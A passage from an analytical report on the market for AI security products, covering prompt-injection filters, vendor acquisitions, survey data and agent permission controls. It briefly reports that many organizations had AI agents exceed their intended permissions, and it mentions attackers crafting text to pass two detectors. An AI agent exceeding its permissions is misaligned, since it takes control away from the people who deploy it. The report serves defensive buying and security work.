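2. Features built into AI and cloud providers' products
3. Controls the organization built itself
4. Products made specifically for AI security

Zeltser's summary gives the ranking without percentages, so the specialists could be a close fourth or a distant one. The sample is also self-selected, because Zeltser asked readers to fill in the survey and a notice in eNews Park Forest opened it to anyone whose job includes securing AI.

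The ranking supports the premise that buyers turn first to what they already have. It gives less support to the idea that model providers are taking customers from the specialists, because provider features came second.

Usage also doesn't always reflect preference. Zeltser and Yu's respondents were least likely to have dedicated controls for agents' credentials, the software that connects agents to tools, and the prompts, documents and memory that agents work from. Their most common worries were credentials and the text that agents work from, which is the text guardrails inspect. The specialists may therefore rank last partly because some buyers haven't addressed the problem yet, which would leave the specialists room to grow.

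Other surveys have found the same reliance on older tools. A survey of 300 US security leaders by the security company Pentera found that they relied heavily on controls not designed for AI (The Hacker News, 2026). Among the 100 respondents to Wiz's *AI Security Readiness*, 13% had adopted tools that check how their AI systems are configured. Both companies sell security products and benefit if buyers feel unprepared.

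A larger survey asked about plans. Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) asked organizations for their main direction of investment in AI security over the next 12 months:

| Main direction | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Consolidate on existing platform vendors | 37% |
| Buy specialist AI security tools | 20% |
| Wait and see | 18% |
| Build their own | 13% |
| Rely on outside services | 12% |

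Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026, according to TechInformed. Check Point, which sponsored the survey, sells the kind of platform that ranked first, and the report repeatedly recommends consolidation. Even so, one respondent in five named specialist tools as the main investment. Among those who chose either platforms or specialist tools, about 65% chose platforms.

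"Platform vendor" could mean a security company such as Check Point, or Microsoft, which supplies a cloud and models as well as security software. The 37% therefore can't show how many customers would move to a provider's safeguards and how many to another outside company's.

The best numbers on demand for dedicated AI security products come from a Microsoft survey, in which 72% of respondents planned to buy a new one and 64% planned to use existing products. At least 36% must have planned to do both. But a dedicated product can come from a company's existing supplier, including Microsoft.

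Tight security budgets are a good reason to expect more bundling. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reports that AI leads new security spending while total budgets barely grow. In a survey by the research firm ETR, the share of organizations expecting to add security vendors fell from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2026. Care's report, which relies on what vendors told him, says companies increasingly pay for AI protection out of existing security budgets, which favors their current vendors.

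Buying from a startup also takes longer. Care puts the sales cycle for a broad product at 8 to 16 months and says that about 80% of large customers run a trial first, whereas a company could switch on its cloud provider's filter the same day. Models also change a great deal in that time, as Anthropic's did between February and September 2026, so a company could replace its model before it finishes negotiating for the filter meant to protect it.

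None of this shows that bundled protection is good enough. In Check Point's survey, only 22% of respondents rated their web application firewalls effective against attacks such as prompt injection. Buyers seem willing to keep using tools they don't trust for this job, which is bad for their security and makes them about as hard for a specialist to sell to as satisfied customers.

### Who bought the guardrail companies

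Larger security companies have bought many of the specialists. This table lists seven deals, some of them for companies that sold more than prompt filters:

| Company bought | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | $400 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Agreement announced September 16, 2025 | Undisclosed, estimated at $300 million |
| Aim | Cato Networks | By September 2025 | – |
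| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | By September 2025 | – |
| Apex | Tenable | By September 2025 | – |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | By December 2025 | – |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | By December 2025 | – |

The Cisco price comes from Alumni Ventures' *AI Is Coming*, an investor's blog post. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* and Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera* give the estimated price for Lakera, and Quiver Quantitative (2025) reprints the company announcement with its date. CTech names the next three deals and Care's report names the last two, but neither gives prices for them.

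Aim is the company that demonstrated EchoLeak, and Protect AI made one of the DeBERTa detectors.

All seven buyers are security or networking companies, and none is known for developing major models or running a large cloud. The deals are evidence that prompt filtering is becoming a feature of larger products, but not that model providers are replacing the specialists. Check Point still offers Lakera's filter as a standalone guardrail product, but customers can now also get it as part of a larger purchase.

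The difference matters much more to a buyer who wants an outside check on the model provider than to a founder who hoped to stay independent, because the buyer could still have that check even if every guardrail startup disappeared.

The acquisition prices are some evidence of demand, but they mostly reflect what the acquirers expected to sell later. At $300 million, Lakera's price was about $4.3 million for each of its 70 employees. Care attributes such deals partly to a shortage of people who understand machine learning, attacks on it and corporate security. He also says that buying a startup is faster than developing the same product, and that the startup has already tested its approach on customers. Check Point said Lakera would become the foundation of its global center for AI security, which is consistent with paying for the team as well as the filter.

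Check Point also claimed detection above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and support for more than 100 languages. These claims may be accurate on Lakera's own test data, but Tasawong and colleagues' tests showed that Lakera doesn't perform equally well in every language it supports. If Check Point paid the $300 million mainly for better detection, independent tests should show that advantage, but so far they haven't.

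### A crowded market and its funding

Many companies still sell separate filters, which suggests that bundled ones have not yet destroyed demand for them. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) counts more than a hundred products that protect prompts, retrieved documents and agents' memory.

The number overstates how many companies depend on prompt filters. It comes from Zeltser and Yu's catalog of 239 AI security products, which sorts them by what they protect and how, with 48 possible combinations. Zeltser found that only 16 products cover a single combination. About a third of the capabilities in the catalog are secondary to a product's main purpose. Many of the hundred are therefore broader security products that include a filter, as one would expect if filters are a commodity.

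Crowding is also common in commodity markets, because a product that is easy to copy attracts many sellers. Zeltser writes that products in the same group differ more in how they operate than in how they look in demonstrations. For example, they may inspect traffic at different points or send customers' prompts to different places. He recommends asking what happens to the customer's application if the vendor's service goes down. These differences give buyers reasons to prefer one product even when the detectors perform about equally.

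Funding is harder to interpret. According to Care's report, companies protecting generative AI raised over $200 million in disclosed venture funding in 2024. Cisco spent twice that amount on Robust Intelligence alone that year. Estimates of the market's total size varied widely. Over three years, AI security accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals but only 3% of the money, according to an analysis by Mike Privette that Zeltser cites. The average AI security deal was therefore about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal. Privette's figures also include products that use AI to protect ordinary systems, so prompt filters received an even smaller share of the money.

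More recent funding totals look healthier, but they cover all of cybersecurity. According to Zorz, funding rose about 50% in the third quarter of 2026 while the number of deals fell at every stage. Care cites a count of 62 early-stage rounds that raised $1.16 billion, an average of about $19 million each. Figures this broad can't show whether the market correction that Schulhoff predicted for guardrail companies has begun.

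More than one in ten of the products in Zeltser and Yu's catalog have already changed owners. Zeltser advises buyers to ask in advance what happens to their contract and data if another vendor takes over. The advice is sensible for any startup's product, especially one that a larger company will probably buy.

### Where a separate detector still helps

A company that runs an open model on its own computers has the strongest reason to use a separate prompt detector. No provider checks its traffic, and the model may be far easier to fool than the newest hosted ones. Sending each prompt to a cloud guardrail would defeat the purpose if the company hosts the model to keep its data in the building. Care says that locally installed products remain critical for regulated industries and for systems with no outside network connection. In Check Point's survey, 29% of organizations were already moving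 AI work to their own data centers or private clouds.

Even these companies may not need to buy a detector, since Prompt Guard 2 and others are free to download. They might pay for maintenance instead, because the developers of a free tool can stop updating it, as LLM Guard's did.

Companies that use several models have a different reason to buy an outside product, which could apply the same policy to every model and spare them from configuring each provider's filters separately. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that use of multiple models is growing, although a few providers dominate.

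But Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor can do that too. The outside product has a clearer advantage with agents, because Microsoft's agent guardrails, for example, cover only agents built in Microsoft's own service. The shared policy may not need a prompt detector. For example, a rule that only the finance team may use a certain model needs only an identity check.

Buyers who switch to an outside vendor can also become dependent on it. Care warns of lock-in with Palo Alto Networks, a security company, as well as with Microsoft and IBM.

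One argument for a separate product is that a provider shouldn't be the only one checking its own work. Its detector may share its model's blind spots, and it has little incentive to publicize failures. However, a second detector must also read the text, and its value depends on whether it catches attacks the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless emails. If their errors are independent, blocking whatever either one flags would catch 96% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless emails. If both miss the same attacks, the second detector adds false alarms without catching any more attacks.

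A buyer can estimate the benefit of using both detectors by running them on the same attacks and counting how many each catches that the other misses. An attacker who can practice on both will look for text that passes both, so the real benefit will be smaller than the estimate.

For many companies, independent testing would be a better use of the money. An outside tester can attack the provider's model and filters before launch and after each major update, without reading every email or slowing anyone down. Anthropic used Gray Swan this way. In Check Point's survey, 56% of organizations had no formal security testing for their AI applications or tested only occasionally.

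Specialist products have no obvious advantage in enforcing a company's own rules. Like general-purpose filters, they can't identify $41.50 as a secret until the customer provides that information. Once the rule is clear, enforcing it often requires no attack detector, as with the car dealer's minimum price. Looser rules, such as keeping a chatbot off the subject of competitors, do require software that interprets text, but developers can already write these rules with Colang, Bedrock and gpt-oss-safeguard.

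Deciding on the rules is the harder part. Zeltser quotes the security writer Frank Wang, who says the industry hasn't worked out which guardrails to enforce or how much autonomy to give an internal agent. A specialist could usefully help a hospital or manufacturer answer those questions, though that service would be closer to consulting than to software.

### Where the product needs no injection detector

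Employees' use of outside AI tools is the strongest reason to buy a security product from a company other than the model provider. If an employee pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account, the text never passes through the company's own applications, so guardrails on those applications can't inspect it. The company would need a tool in the employee's browser, on their laptop or on its own network.

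Demand for tools that keep employees from leaking data through AI is well documented. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports an O'Reilly survey in which security teams worried more about these leaks than about AI-written phishing and other attacks. In ETR's survey, 36% of respondents named keeping sensitive data out of prompts as their hardest data protection problem, twice the share that named the next most common one. Netskope (2026) found that 88% of organizations couldn't tell personal AI accounts from corporate ones. Netskope sells tools for this, but O'Reilly and ETR have less to gain from showing demand.

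The job requires a data filter and a way to identify the account, but not an injection detector, because the employee isn't attacking anything. Security companies that already monitor browsers and networks are well placed to sell this, which again favors bundling with a security platform. The tool also has to be convenient. In Check Point's survey, 42% of organizations said that employees bypass AI security controls that slow them down.

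Audit records don't require a detector either. A company that uses agents from several suppliers may want one log of who asked for what, which documents an agent read and what it sent, but each provider can log only its own part. In Check Point's survey, 44% of organizations couldn't trace where sensitive data went once it entered an AI system, and only 14% both enforced and audited their AI policies. Regulation will probably increase demand for such records. TechInformed reports that the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, apply from December 2027.

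But specialists had made little use of this opportunity by the end of 2025, when Care found that most vendors lacked ready-made compliance templates and automated reports. A central log also creates a risk, because it collects every sensitive prompt in one place.

The remaining product, which Care expects to last, controls what each agent may do. Suppose the email assistant tries to send the supplier a reply containing text from the pricing memo. The control system confirms that the assistant is working for a purchasing clerk, that the recipient is outside the company and that the memo is for internal use only. It can stop the message without having to detect an attack in the supplier's email, which helps when the attack reads like ordinary business.

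A detector's score can still be useful as one signal among several. For example, the system might let the assistant send routine replies on its own but ask the employee to approve them after the detector flags an email as suspicious. A mistake by the detector would then take a few seconds of the employee's time rather than lose an email or leak a memo.

According to TechInformed, an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance study found that 53% of organizations had agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47% had a security incident involving an agent within a year. Zenity, which sells agent security, commissioned the study, which is a reason for some caution about the numbers. Even so, controlling what agents do seems to be a larger and more practical problem than getting a filter to catch one more percent of injections.

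Customers whose agents run on several platforms have a good reason to buy from an outside company. Anthropic's action checks work inside Claude Code but can't control an agent that another company runs. The outside company would need access to each agent's requests and tool calls, and someone would have to keep the permissions correct. These requirements make the product harder to install than a text filter and harder to replace.

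The deals for Astrix, Apono and Cyata suggest that large companies are absorbing this category too, so its vendors may not stay independent even if the category survives, as Care expects.

Before paying for any of these functions, a company should check whether it already has them. Zeltser (2026), in *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product*, points out that established vendors often add AI features to products their customers already own, and that another team in the company may already be running the control. He also suggests asking whether a new product works on its own or only as part of a larger platform. The purchasing department might find that its existing email security software can already hold messages that contain internal documents, in which case it should connect the assistant to that software.

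### The precedent of web application firewalls

Web application firewalls are an encouraging precedent for companies that sell filters. Cloud platforms and content delivery networks offer these firewalls alongside hosting, but security companies still sell them too. They also remain common. In Check Point's survey, 86% of respondents rated how well theirs handled AI attacks, and the question didn't apply to the other 14%.

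Some sellers are following the same path with AI. F5, a longtime seller of web application firewalls, bought CalypsoAI. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a directory of security products, lists a "Generative Application Firewall" from the startup NeuralTrust.

The precedent is weaker where the provider can fix the problem for everyone. When a flaw in common web software becomes public, a firewall vendor can add a rule that protects its customers until they update their own servers, which may take months. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer at once, so customers did not need an outside filter to protect them while they updated their own systems. A company running an old open model on its own computers, much like the owner of an old website, has to protect software that nobody else will fix. It may want to pay for a filter until it can replace the model.
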